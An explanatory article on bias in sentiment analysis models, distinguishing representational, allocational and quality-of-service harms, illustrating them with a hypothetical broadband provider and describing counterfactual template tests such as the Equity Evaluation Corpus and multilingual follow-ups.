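# Representational and Allocational Harm from Biased Sentiment Models, and How the Application Decides Severity

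## What sentiment models do and how they can harm groups

A sentiment model scores or labels a text by how positive or negative it is, or by how strongly it expresses an emotion such as anger. Companies run these models on product reviews and customer messages, and researchers run them on tweets and parliamentary speeches. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues note in *Bias Beyond English* (2023) that sentiment models are among the most widely deployed language technologies, with uses in hundreds of languages.

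Sentiment models can also treat social groups unequally. A model may score a sentence lower because the sentence mentions an immigrant, or it may make more errors on messages written in a dialect. How much harm this does depends at least partly on how people use the score, which is usually as an input to something else, such as a chart, a ranking, or a performance review.

### What goes in and what comes out

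The input to a sentiment model is usually a short text, such as a review, a post or one sentence of a speech. The simplest output is a label, typically negative, neutral or positive. Many models instead return a whole number from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). This scale suits online reviews because the customer's star rating can serve as the label. Other models return a number between 0 and 1 for the intensity of an emotion, so "I am furious" should score higher on anger than "I am a bit annoyed".

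Many current systems return numbers between 0 and 1 that represent probability rather than intensity. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of product called decision models, several of which vendors released in September and October 2026. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel came a day late and that this was slightly irritating. The probability of "negative" might be 0.97 because the message is clearly negative, even though its intensity is low. A company that sorted its complaints by this probability, mistaking it for intensity, would put mild but unmistakable complaints ahead of furious messages written with sarcasm.

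The target of the sentiment also matters. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) lists products, films, people, ideas and policies among the possible targets. A model that gives a whole text a single score does not separate sentiment toward different targets. For example, "Fatima sorted out a dreadful mess" is negative about the mess but positive about Fatima.

### Training on labelled text, or writing a prompt

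Developers traditionally train a sentiment model on many texts labeled with the correct sentiment. For *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) collected 6,381 Turkish reviews from shopping sites and had two people label them. A review that complained of a small fit and poor fabric was labeled negative, one that advised ordering a larger size and called the quality middling was labeled neutral, and one that called the item comfortable and recommended it was labeled positive. The researchers trained several models on four fifths of the reviews and tested them on the remaining 1,274.

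One of those models was logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text. It labelled 79.6% of the test reviews correctly. The best model, a neural network, labelled 83.7% correctly. Its developers had trained it on a large body of unlabelled Turkish text, and Karakaş and Şimşek then fine-tuned it by training it further on the labelled reviews.

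A general language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can now do the same job without any labelled examples. The developer writes a prompt that describes the task, defines the labels and asks for one of them. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine prompted models with a sentiment model fine-tuned on 13,000 labelled examples from parliamentary debates. Only two of the nine did consistently worse than the fine-tuned model, but the prompted models were slower and more expensive, and their outputs were less predictable. As of late 2026, results for emotions are similar. Across ten datasets in five languages, Piccolo and colleagues found that the three best systems not trained on the datasets scored about one point out of 100 below models fine-tuned on them, though the test sets were too small to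 rule out a gap of four or five points.

The Turkish study suggests the opposite. Among the prompted models that answered every item, the best reached 77.3%, below plain logistic regression. Nearly all of the difficulty was with neutral reviews, and one model labelled 70% of them positive. Without the neutral reviews, the best prompted models matched the fine-tuned one. The prompted models were fairly small open ones, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems, but "neutral" could plausibly be hard for any of them. Annotators have to decide whether a mixed or purely factual review counts as neutral, and a prompt that contains only the word does not include their decision. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested a prompted decision model on 46 test sets from published papers, covering many tasks besides sentiment. It did worse than the original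 method on 34 of them, and they attributed 18 of those shortfalls mainly to a labelling convention that the label's name leaves out.

A sentiment model will often be wrong, however it is built. Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Emo-Jev*, prompted five current language models for sentiment labels. The best accuracy was about 60% with five labels and about 72% with three. Some of the errors are probably on texts that sensible readers would also disagree about. Anyone using such a model should still expect frequent errors for everyone, and these become a problem for social groups when they affect some groups more than others.

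### People written about and people who write

Suppose a sentiment model gives "My Turkish neighbour came round for dinner" a 3, and gives the same sentence without the word "Turkish" a 4. The score is one point lower only because the sentence mentions the neighbour's nationality. This wrongs Turkish people, who didn't write the sentence and may never learn that it exists.

The second sentence is "The engineer was dead helpful." In parts of northern England "dead" means "very", so the sentence is warm praise. A model trained mostly on text in which "dead" accompanies bad news could well score it 2. This time the mistake harms the writer, whose opinion is recorded as roughly the opposite of what they meant.

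Training could produce both faults. In a model that adds up word weights, a nationality that appeared mainly in unhappy reviews gets a negative weight, which lowers the score of every sentence that mentions it. A dialect word that was rare in the training data gets a weight based on how people outside the dialect use it. Larger neural networks do not simply add up weights, but they can learn the same associations, including from the unlabelled text used in pretraining. Developers who prompt an existing model have no labelled dataset of their own to search for the cause.

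A score gap is the average difference in score between texts that are identical except for the group they mention, as with the neighbour. A reliability gap is a difference between groups in how often or in which direction the scores are wrong, as with customers who say "dead helpful".

Researchers have not always distinguished the people a text mentions from the people who write it. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they used "racial bias" to mean quite different things. In some papers it meant that sentiment models gave different intensity scores to sentences containing African American and European American first names, which concerns the people named. In others it meant that programs for detecting offensive language rated tweets with features of African-American English as more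 offensive, which concerns the people tweeting. The same person can be in both groups, as when someone writes "As a deaf customer I found the staff very patient."

### Representational and allocational harm

The usual terms for the harms such faults cause date from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented *The Problem With Bias*, a paper whose subtitle contrasts "allocative" with "representational" harms. That December, Crawford presented the distinction to a much larger audience in a keynote at NIPS, the biggest machine learning conference.

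An allocational harm (Crawford's "allocative" means the same) occurs when a system leads to resources or opportunities being shared unfairly between groups. Gizmodo's report on the keynote, *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, gives her hypothetical example of a bank whose software repeatedly rejects women's mortgage applications. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise it. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, Crawford described searching for pictures of a "CEO" and getting rows of white men in suits. The first woman to appear was quite often a Barbie doll. Such results give a skewed picture of who runs companies, even though nobody loses a job at the moment of the search.

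Crawford complained that computer scientists had mostly studied allocational harm and neglected representational harm. One likely reason is that allocational harm is easier to measure. A refused mortgage has a date and an applicant, and a researcher can count refusals by sex. The effect of many slightly insulting search results is harder to measure because it is spread over years and across everyone who sees them.

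Representational harm can also lead to allocational harm. Crawford cited a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for a name common among Black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements are demeaning in themselves, and a job applicant may also be rejected if an employer sees them and wrongly concludes that the applicant has a criminal record.

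The distinction spread quickly, and Blodgett and colleagues used it to sort the 146 papers they surveyed. Researchers still disagree about how to classify a system that simply works worse for one group.

### The claim that harm depends on the application

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) briefly apply this vocabulary to sentiment models as background in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. They write that biased models are likely to spread representational harm by systematically linking minoritised groups (those that a society pushes to its margins) with more negative sentiment. The models can also spread allocational harm by being "less stable at sentiment prediction" when a text contains certain demographic information. Because sentiment analysis is often one component of a larger system, "the specific harm depends on the application".

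The severity of a sentiment model's error seems to depend on the application, meaning the whole product or procedure that uses the score, including the people who act on it. The range of existing uses supports this. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) names public health among the fields that such systems could improve, and the suppression of dissidents among the things they could make easier. The same error is unlikely to matter equally in both.

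But Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues do not test the claim. Their experiments measure whether models trained across languages have larger score gaps, and do not involve an application. They acknowledge that without a particular use in mind, they can detect bias but cannot estimate which harms would follow from it. The companion paper, *Bias Beyond English*, has the same difficulty. Its charts shade a band of small score gaps to make them easier to read, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call the band's width arbitrary because what counts as "no bias" differs between applications. The 2020 survey shows a similar omission in other work. Of its 146 papers, 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

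The three sentences also leave unclear whether "less stable" means that the model makes more mistakes when a text mentions a certain group, or that its scores change with small changes of wording. They leave open, too, whether representational harm depends on the application in the way that allocational harm does. Allocational harm requires a procedure that distributes something, such as money or places in a queue. On Crawford's account, a demeaning portrayal is a harm even if no one is denied anything, which suggests that a biased score could be harmful wherever it occurs. However, an unread score in a database does not portray a group to anyone.

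### One model, three uses

A hypothetical broadband provider receives about 10,000 customer messages a month and runs each through the same sentiment model, which returns a score from 1 to 5. An analyst averages the scores for a monthly report, which managers read to see whether customers are getting happier. The complaints team works through a queue sorted from lowest score to highest, and customers further down have to wait because the team cannot answer everything on the same day. A support agent earns a quarterly bonus if the messages that mention the agent by name average at least 4. Each use has its own decision rule for turning scores into outcomes: an average for the report, a ranking for the queue and a cut-off for the bonus.

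Suppose the model has two faults. It scores some messages that contain a Turkish name one point too low, and it tends to score complaints from people writing in a second language as neutral, perhaps because these writers use fewer strong words.

In the monthly report, both faults may not show up in an average over thousands of messages. In the queue, the second-language fault harms customers with serious complaints by moving them towards the bottom, where they wait longer for help. The fault with Turkish names moves messages up the queue by scoring them too low, so a customer who writes to praise an agent called Mehmet gets a quicker reply than necessary. When the bonuses are worked out, the same missing point lowers Mehmet's average. The 2023 passage lists negative associations of this sort under representational harm, but Mehmet also loses his bonus if his average drops from 4.05 to 3.95.

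## Deciding which kind of harm a fault causes

The 2023 passage by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ties negative associations to representational harm and unstable prediction to allocational harm. Mehmet's lost bonus fits this division poorly. He loses money, a clear allocational harm, because the model links Turkish names with negative sentiment.

The slow replies to second-language customers are even harder to classify. The model is less accurate on these customers' complaints than on other people's, but it doesn't portray the customers badly. Researchers have variously classed this kind of failure as allocational harm, representational harm, or a separate category, and some treat it as a property of the model that is not yet a harm.

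### Where unequal performance belongs

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues don't explain why they count unstable prediction as allocational. One possible reason is that people mostly use sentiment models to make decisions, such as which complaint to answer first. If the model is wrong more often for one group, that group gets more of the wrong decisions. But this reasoning assumes that the model is used to make a decision. If the broadband provider scrapped its queue and kept only the monthly report, the model would be just as unreliable for second-language customers, but its errors would no longer lengthen their wait.

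By contrast, Blodgett and colleagues' 2020 survey lists "differences in system performance for different social groups" under representational harms, next to denigrating language. This was partly for convenience. They explain in a footnote that the surveyed papers differed mainly in whether they dealt with stereotyping, and that most of the rest had motives too unclear to sort further. The placement is therefore only weak support for treating performance differences as representational harms.

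*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) offers a better argument, drawn from programs that tag photographs. One example is a system that applies the tag "human" more accurately to pictures of white people than to pictures of other racial groups. Another is a system that doesn't apply the tag "person" to people wearing hijabs. An accuracy test would find both faults, but they are also demeaning, and would be even if nobody lost anything by them.

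Sentiment models can make errors of this sort. A model that scores "dead helpful" as negative ignores a common northern English usage, and a speaker who saw the score could fairly conclude that the developers had other people in mind. But a wrong score on a message about a router is a much milder insult than a failure to detect a person, and most sentiment errors are probably of the milder kind.

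In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed computing research on harm and put unequal performance in its own category, quality-of-service harm. Their other categories are representational, allocative and interpersonal harms, and harms to society at large. Much of their evidence concerns speech recognition. One study in the review found that such systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Some people changed the way they talked to be understood, and some felt that the product was not meant for them. The best reason for a separate category is that these harms can arise without the system demeaning anyone or allocating anything.

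Quality-of-service harm remains a separate category in later work. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for practitioners, distinguishes it from allocative harm, and *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, uses all five categories from the 2022 review.

The category of quality-of-service harm fits sentiment models less well than it fits voice assistants. Someone talking to a voice assistant usually notices a mistake and can try again. A customer who emails a broadband company may not know that a model has scored the email, and so has no reason to rephrase it or feel snubbed. The remaining harm is worse service, and when that service consists of staff time that the company has to ration, the harm is very hard to tell apart from an allocational one. Shelby and colleagues note that poor performance in a consequential setting, such as video job applications,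 can lead to allocative harm too.

Blodgett (2021), in *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral dissertation by the survey's lead author, also discusses quality-of-service harm but lists it as one of six kinds of representational harm. The definition covers errors on text about a group as well as text by a group, so people can be harmed without having used the system. The dissertation's main examples show that one reliability gap can cause several harms, which makes the kinds hard to separate. If a program for detecting toxic language wrongly flags posts in African American Language more often than other posts, speakers of that language get a worse service. The program also repeats an old prejudice that their language is improper, and it may keep their posts out of public discussion.

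In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) kept representational and allocational harm and added "capability fairness", which means that a language model performs equally well for different groups or that any difference is justified. They added it because comparing a model's accuracy across groups is far easier than tracing who lost a job or a loan, and because they expect that differences in accuracy will often lead to harm later. Seven of the 17 benchmarks they list measured capability, and none directly measured how resources were shared out.

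Much of the disagreement goes away if performance and its consequences have separate names. A reliability gap is a property of the model, so a tester can establish it without knowing who uses the model or for what. Whether the gap harms anyone depends on how people use the model's scores. It may lead to worse service, a lost opportunity or an insult, or it may have no effect because nobody uses the scores.

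### Whether a score gap is a harm in itself

Researchers disagree less openly about score gaps. Shelby and colleagues list among the systems that demean social groups sentiment models that are more likely to rate mentions of disability or LGBTQ identities as negative. Blodgett is more cautious, calling such gaps "undesirable correlations" and arguing in the dissertation that they have little moral significance by themselves. To call a gap harmful, a researcher needs to know the task, where the system is used, how the scores differ and what results from the difference.

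On this account, a gap is more likely to be harmful if it matches an existing prejudice or means worse performance for actual users. That seems right. A model that scored sentences about accountants slightly too low would be faulty, but it would not add to a long history of contempt for them.

Blodgett considers the objection that any gap is troubling, whatever its direction, because it implies that the group ought to matter. The reply is that requiring identical scores can also do harm. Many slurs are aimed at particular groups, and if a toxicity model had to score a slur the same whoever it was aimed at, its scores would not reflect what those groups experience. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues accept this point for hate speech detection. They designed their test sentences so that the group mentioned should make no difference. This answers the objection for those sentences, but not for everything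 customers write.

The type of test doesn't show the type of harm either. Katzman and colleagues sorted the ways of measuring unfairness in image tagging into five families, including comparisons of accuracy and tests that alter one detail of a picture. They looked for four representational harms: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing, and treating social groups as natural and fixed. Each family of tests could detect all four. A counterfactual test on a sentiment model probably has the same limitation. It can find the point missing from the scores of messages about Mehmet, but it can't show whether the result is an insult, a lost bonus or both.

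### Why representational harm matters in its own right

The 2020 survey suggests that researchers were often unclear about which harm they were studying. Few of its 146 papers proposed techniques for allocational harm, but 58 proposed a way to measure or reduce stereotyping, and 50 gave stereotyping as a motive. Only 15 of the papers dealt with sentiment analysis, and all 146 were available before May 2020.

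In their stated motives, 16% of the papers conflated representational and allocational harm. A typical such paper measured stereotyping in a system, then justified the work by citing a possible effect on résumé filtering, often without measuring that effect. Whether stereotyping leads to such effects is a difficult empirical question.

Blodgett and colleagues also object to this reasoning because it implies that a stereotype doesn't matter unless it deprives someone of a job. They argue that representational harms matter in their own right. People use language to name social groups and pass on beliefs about them, and those beliefs help keep some groups below others. For example, stereotypes of Black women in literature, news and television have served to justify their oppression. They also point to campaigns against calling immigrants "illegal", whose organizers evidently think the word does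 damage apart from its effect on any particular job or visa.

This is a good argument against treating representational harm as only an early sign of something worse. It doesn't follow that every faulty score is harmful, because beliefs can't support a hierarchy until they reach someone.

### Separating what a system does from what follows

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps more carefully, using the philosopher J. L. Austin's analysis of how people do things by speaking. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters a sequence of words, makes a request by uttering them, and causes effects, such as somebody passing the salt or passing the pepper by mistake.

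Corvi and colleagues apply this to systems that generate language. They treat the words and the act performed with them as the system's behaviour, and all harms as effects. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are therefore behaviours that cause representational harm. The harm itself is "entrenchment", meaning that the output reinforces a hierarchy in which some groups have more power, status or opportunity than others.

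An appendix extends the scheme to allocational and quality-of-service harms, which Corvi and colleagues describe as "enactment". In enactment, the output causes or influences an actual distribution of status, resources or opportunities that follows the hierarchy. Quality-of-service harm often occurs as soon as the output appears, because a bad answer is itself bad service. Allocational harm may occur later and may involve a human reviewer, as when a bank employee acts on a program's mortgage recommendation.

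A customer of the broadband provider writes "Mehmet came round and fixed the router", and the model returns a 3. It would have returned a 4 if the engineer had been called Martin. By returning a 3, the model classifies the message as neutral. The score may have no further effect at this point. Later, it may pull Mehmet's average below the bonus cut-off, which would be enactment. If a manager sees the average and comes to think less of Turkish staff, that would be entrenchment. "Bias" could refer to any of these events, which is a good reason to specify which one is meant.

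The scheme does not fit a sentiment score perfectly. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output can entrench a hierarchy only if it first brings the hierarchy to mind, for instance by mentioning one of the groups in it. Here the model only returned a number, and it was the customer who mentioned Mehmet. A single score of 3 is also not wrong in itself, since the fault appears only when someone compares many messages about Mehmet with similar messages about Martin.

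Rauh and colleagues distinguish an "instance harm", such as a slur, which a single output can cause, from a "distributional harm", which shows up only across many outputs. They give the average sentiment score for each group as one example of how to measure the second kind. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework deals with particular outputs and would need some adaptation to cover distributions or performance. They do count image tags as generated language, so the label "negative" displayed beside a Turkish name might qualify, though a column of numbers fits less well.

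### A score that nobody reads

Suppose the provider runs its model over ten years of messages, saves the scores and never opens the file. The model has scored many of the messages that name a Turkish agent one point too low. Has this harmed Turkish people?

Taken literally, Corvi and colleagues' account implies that a system can cause representational harm even if no one reads its output. They hold that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched at the moment a system generates a representation that involves it. Effects on people's beliefs and feelings may come at the same time or later. One advantage of this view is that a tester can look for harm in the outputs without having to track down readers.

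But in another appendix, Corvi and colleagues argue that the output of a language system gets its meaning from the person who hears or reads it. They take this position to avoid attributing intentions to a machine. If meaning needs a reader, an unread file has none, and it is hard to see how it could entrench anything. The tension probably arises because they mainly had in mind a person using a chatbot. That person reads the answer more or less as the system generates it, so it makes little difference whether generation or reading is the moment that counts. With a stored file, someone may read the output years later or never.

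Katzman and colleagues give a clearer answer. They argue that representational harm works through people's understandings, beliefs and attitudes about a group, and so affects the group's standing in society. They stress that people encounter image tags, for instance when they search their photographs or when a blind user listens to a description of a picture. They contrast these tags with the object labels in a semi-autonomous car, which software can use to avoid a collision without anyone looking at them. The unread file is like the car's labels, except that not even software uses it, so on this view it has not affected the standing of Turkish people.

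Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, define representational harm by its effect on people's thoughts, feelings and emotions. They treat hostile behaviour as evidence of the harm rather than the harm itself. They describe a loan applicant who gets the loan even though an algorithm labels them a credit risk. The applicant has lost nothing material but may come to think less of themselves. Mehmet could be in the same position if he kept his bonus but saw his low scores on a screen and began to dread talking to customers. Katzman and colleagues would hesitate to call this representational harm, because they reserve the term for harm to the standing of a whole group, while Chien and Danks include harm to one person. The unread file is harmless on Chien and Danks's account too, because it changes nobody's thoughts or feelings.

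They add that a negative association is not always wrong. Depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may be acceptable if it accurately describes the economy, and could even help the government design better policy. This defence does little to justify a score gap like the one in the running example. The messages about Mehmet and Martin report the same repair, so the lower score does not describe any difference between them.

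There is still some case for saying that the file does harm. Most people would think it wrongs them to be mocked behind their backs, even if they never heard of it and nobody thought less of them. What seems objectionable there, though, is the mocker's contempt, and a sentiment model presumably has none. But if the provider's managers know about the missing point and leave it uncorrected because nobody has complained, Turkish staff have a legitimate grievance before anyone opens the file. That grievance is about the managers' behavior, not an effect of the scores.

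It seems more accurate to call the unread file a risk than a harm, because an analyst might open it next year or a developer might train the next model on it. The risk doesn't depend on Turkish people reading the scores. Rauh and colleagues point out that text can harm the people it describes even if they never see it. Obviously, this can happen when someone else reads it.

### What this means for the role of the application

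These views have different implications for the claim that the harm depends on the application. If representational harm occurs as soon as a model produces a score, then some of the harm is the same in every application, and the choice of application can only add to it. This would be an exception to the claim, but a weak one for sentiment models, because a score alone can convey little without a reader.

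If representational harm lies in beliefs about a group, as Katzman and colleagues argue, the application matters a great deal, but for different reasons than it does with allocational harm. Severity depends on how many people see the scores, who they are, and whether the scores appear in a form that invites conclusions about the group. An application can therefore cause serious harm of one kind and almost none of the other. The complaints queue might delay hundreds of customers while no employee ever looks at a score. A chart of average sentiment by nationality of agent might cost nobody any money, at least at first, but lead forty managers to believe that customers dislike Turkish staff. The two applications can't be ranked by severity until someone specifies which kind of harm is meant.

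In Chien and Danks's view, severity also depends on the individual. One agent might be unbothered by a low score while another resigns over it, so two companies with the same software and bonus rules could do different amounts of harm. This makes the harm hard to predict from a description of the application. Chien and Danks recommend involving psychologists and members of the affected groups, and warn that surveying users after every interaction would annoy them and bias the results.

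The claim about the application is therefore still true on most of these views, as long as "application" includes the people who only look at the scores as well as those who act on them.

### Three questions for sorting a fault

A company that finds a fault in its sentiment model can sort it by asking:

1. Who is affected? They may be people written about, people who write, or both.
2. What did the model do? It may have a score gap, a reliability gap, or both.
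3. What followed? Someone may have read the scores and formed a view of the group, a decision rule may have turned the scores into a gain or loss, or the scores may have had no effect.

The company can tell which kind of harm occurred only from the answer to the third question. The other two questions help it choose a test and identify the people to ask about.

The model is less reliable for customers who write in a second language, and its errors lean towards neutral, so these customers wait longer in the queue while staff spend their time on others. This is an allocational harm, though it could also reasonably be called a quality-of-service harm. The label makes little practical difference as long as the company notices the wait. There is no representational harm unless employees see the neutral scores and decide that these customers complain about nothing.

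**The monthly report.** Suppose the analyst adds a page listing the agents whose names appear most often in low-scoring messages, so that managers can offer them training. Mehmet, Ayşe and Emre are near the top because the model scores messages lower when they contain Turkish names. Several managers read the page and conclude that Turkish staff are bad with customers. Nobody's pay or duties change, so the harm is representational. The added page caused it, since the original report contained only an overall average, from which managers could not have concluded anything about Turkish staff.

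In the bonus example, the people and the score gap are the same as in the report. Mehmet loses his bonus, which is an allocational harm. The manager who approves the payments then notices that Ayşe and Emre have missed theirs too, and takes this as evidence about Turkish employees in general. This is a representational harm, so the bonus scheme has caused both kinds. If Mehmet alone had missed out, the manager might only have thought less of him, which would be unfair but would not meet Katzman and colleagues' definition of representational harm. The company can pay all three bonuses once it discovers the fault, but the manager may still hold that belief about Turkish employees.

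## Testing whether a model scores some groups more negatively

The broadband provider can't detect its model's bias against Turkish names just by comparing Mehmet's average score with Martin's. If messages about Mehmet average 3.9 and those about Martin average 4.2, the model may be at fault, but Mehmet may also be slower at fixing routers or get angrier customers. To separate these explanations, a tester needs pairs of messages that differ only in the name. Customers almost never write such pairs, so testers write them.

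### How a counterfactual test works

The tester starts with template sentences that have a blank for the person, such as "The conversation with ___ was annoying." Many templates have a second blank for an emotion word, so that the set covers praise as well as complaints. The tester fills the first blank with a term for one group, then with a term for another group, and changes nothing else. The model scores both versions, and the two scores should be equal if the group doesn't affect how positive the sentence is.

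Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues calculate the score gap as the average difference over all the pairs:

score gap = (1/N) × Σ [R(sᵢ, a) − R(sᵢ, b)]

N is the number of pairs, sᵢ is the i-th sentence, and R is the model's score. The letter a stands for the version that mentions the privileged group and b for the version that mentions the minoritised group. The gap is positive when the minoritised group gets lower scores and negative when the privileged group does. With scores from 1 to 5, the gap can range from −4 to 4.

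Here are four invented pairs, with Martin as a and Mehmet as b.

| Sentence | Martin | Mehmet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ___ came round and fixed the router. | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The conversation with ___ was annoying. | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ___ found the fault in ten minutes. | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| ___ never turned up. | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The differences add up to 1, so the score gap is 1/4, or 0.25. The model scores Mehmet lower on average, although it scores him higher in the last pair. Four pairs are too few to conclude anything, since a one-point change in a single score would move the gap to 0 or to 0.5. The model might also have learned something odd about the name "Mehmet" that doesn't apply to "Ayşe" or "Emre". Serious tests therefore use thousands of pairs and many names for each group.

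### The first large test

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the test set that most later work builds on. It has 8,640 short English sentences made from 11 templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, such as "annoyed" or "furious", and the other four are neutral, such as "I saw ___ in the market." Each sentence refers to a person either by one of 40 first names, half of them common among African Americans and half among European Americans, or by a phrase from one of ten pairs, such as "my sister" and "my brother".

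The test was part of a competition to predict emotion in tweets. Along with the tweets, the 50 teams had to score a second set of sentences without being told where they came from. The teams learned the purpose of these sentences only afterwards, so they couldn't tune their systems to them. They sent in 219 submissions, each giving scores from 0 to 1, either for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for valence, meaning how positive the text was.

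Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the submissions had a statistically significant gender difference, meaning they scored one gender higher more consistently than chance would explain. Of the 36 valence submissions, 22 scored sentences about women as more positive and nine scored those about men as more positive. On the fear task, 23 of 46 submissions gave higher scores to sentences about men and 12 to sentences about women.

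The results for race were more one-sided. Of the 36 valence submissions, 29 scored sentences with African American names lower, four scored them higher, and three had no significant difference. Most submissions also gave African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy.

These differences were mostly small. Among submissions with a significant difference, the average was at most 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the largest difference for any single pair was 0.34. The 0.03 average overstates the score gap as defined above, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the pairs favouring each group separately. In the 29 valence submissions, the average difference was 0.011 in pairs where African American names scored lower and 0.003 in pairs where they scored higher. Kiritchenko and Mohammad write that whether consistent differences of this size would have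 significant consequences "depends on the particular application".

The submissions without a significant gender difference look more noisy than unbiased. On anger, their scores moved by about 0.04 when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as in the other submissions, but the increases and decreases cancelled out. Most of these submissions also did poorly on the real tweets.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad couldn't identify the cause of the differences, but they also tested a simple system of their own that learned word weights only from the competition's tweets. It gave sentences with African American names slightly higher valence, the opposite of the usual pattern, and its differences by race were under 0.002. The tweets alone therefore don't explain why 29 submissions scored sentences with these names lower. Much of the pattern probably came from the other resources that teams added, such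 as word lists and networks trained on larger bodies of text.

### Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German

For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with native speakers to adapt the templates to four more languages. The German templates needed grammatical gender and case endings, for example, and the Japanese ones needed active and passive forms. They also chose groups that face prejudice where each language is spoken. The Japanese test covers minorities such as Koreans and Okinawans, the German test covers immigrant groups targeted by hate, and the Spanish test uses first names associated with migrants. The Chinese test covers only gender.

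They then trained models on Amazon reviews and their star ratings. Some were simple word-weight models that learned only from the reviews, and others were neural networks pre-trained on a large body of general text. The pre-trained models had smaller gaps overall in every language. This is somewhat surprising, since general text contains a lot of prejudice that product reviews don't. One possible explanation is that a group's name is rare in reviews, so a model trained only on reviews may give it a large weight because of a few negative ones.

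The other 2023 study, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, examines a common shortcut called cross-lingual transfer. A developer with few labelled Japanese reviews can take a network pre-trained on many languages, fine-tune it on English reviews, and use it on Japanese text. The transferred models usually had larger gaps than models built from one language only, even though they had trained on about ten times as many reviews.

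To find the source, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also built models that were pre-trained on multilingual text but fine-tuned on reviews in the target language. In most cases the gap had already grown at this stage, so the pre-training text was responsible. The exceptions were the racial gap in Spanish and the gender gap in Chinese, where the English reviews were responsible. Racial gaps rose in German and Spanish but hardly changed in Japanese and English. The researchers suggest this may depend on shared prejudices. A model is unlikely to learn much about Okinawans from English text, but German shares categories such as "Arab" with other Western languages.

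In this second study, no model in any language scored the privileged racial group more negatively on average. But models often scored men more negatively than women, as had most of the 2018 valence submissions. One reason, according to *Bias Beyond English*, is that a sentiment model can pick up stereotypes of men as violent or aggressive. A model that sorted biographies by profession would be more likely to favour men, because it would associate them with prestigious jobs.

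### What an average hides

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues convert the 2018 figure of 3% of the score range to 0.12 on their own scale. A gap of 0.12 could mean that a model takes one point off 12 of every 100 sentences about a minoritised group, or that it turns three of every 100 from very positive to very negative. The average is the same, but a customer whose very positive review is scored as very negative is affected differently from one whose 4 is scored as a 3.

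A table of paired scores distinguishes the two. The rows are the score with one group in the sentence, the columns are the score with the other, and each cell counts the pairs with that combination. This invented example has 100 pairs:

| | Mehmet 1 | Mehmet 2 | Mehmet 3 | Mehmet 4 | Mehmet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Martin 1** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Martin 2** | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Martin 3** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
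| **Martin 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **Martin 5** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The pairs on the diagonal got the same score with either name. The three in the bottom left corner lost four points each, for a total of 12 points over 100 pairs, or an average gap of 0.12. In the milder model, that corner would be empty and 12 pairs would sit just below the diagonal. If there were also 12 pairs just above it, the average gap would be zero, even though the name had changed the score in 24 of the 100 pairs.

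In Chinese, the ordinary model and the transferred one had gender gaps of similar size but in opposite directions. The ordinary model's scores mostly moved by one step, while the transferred model's often jumped from one end of the scale to the other. In German, the word-weight model in *Bias Beyond English* tended to go from very positive to very negative when a sentence mentioned a minority, while the pre-trained model more often went from neutral to negative. Tables of these score changes also show whether a fault mainly affects praise, complaints or neutral remarks. A company would need to know this to work out how the fault affects a ranking or a bonus.

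### Disability, age, religion and sexuality

The first of these tests covered race and gender, but some of the largest differences in scores concern disability. *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) gives examples from TextBlob, a free sentiment tool that scores text from −1 to 1. TextBlob scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.5.

The researchers first checked whether posts about disability score low because people write more negatively about the subject. They took Reddit and Twitter posts containing the words "disability" or "disabled" and replaced only those words with other terms. The posts scored roughly neutral when no group was mentioned. The neural model DistilBERT gave them an average score of −0.44 with clinical terms for disabilities and −0.12 with terms for people without disabilities. The low scores therefore came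 mainly from the terms rather than the rest of the text.

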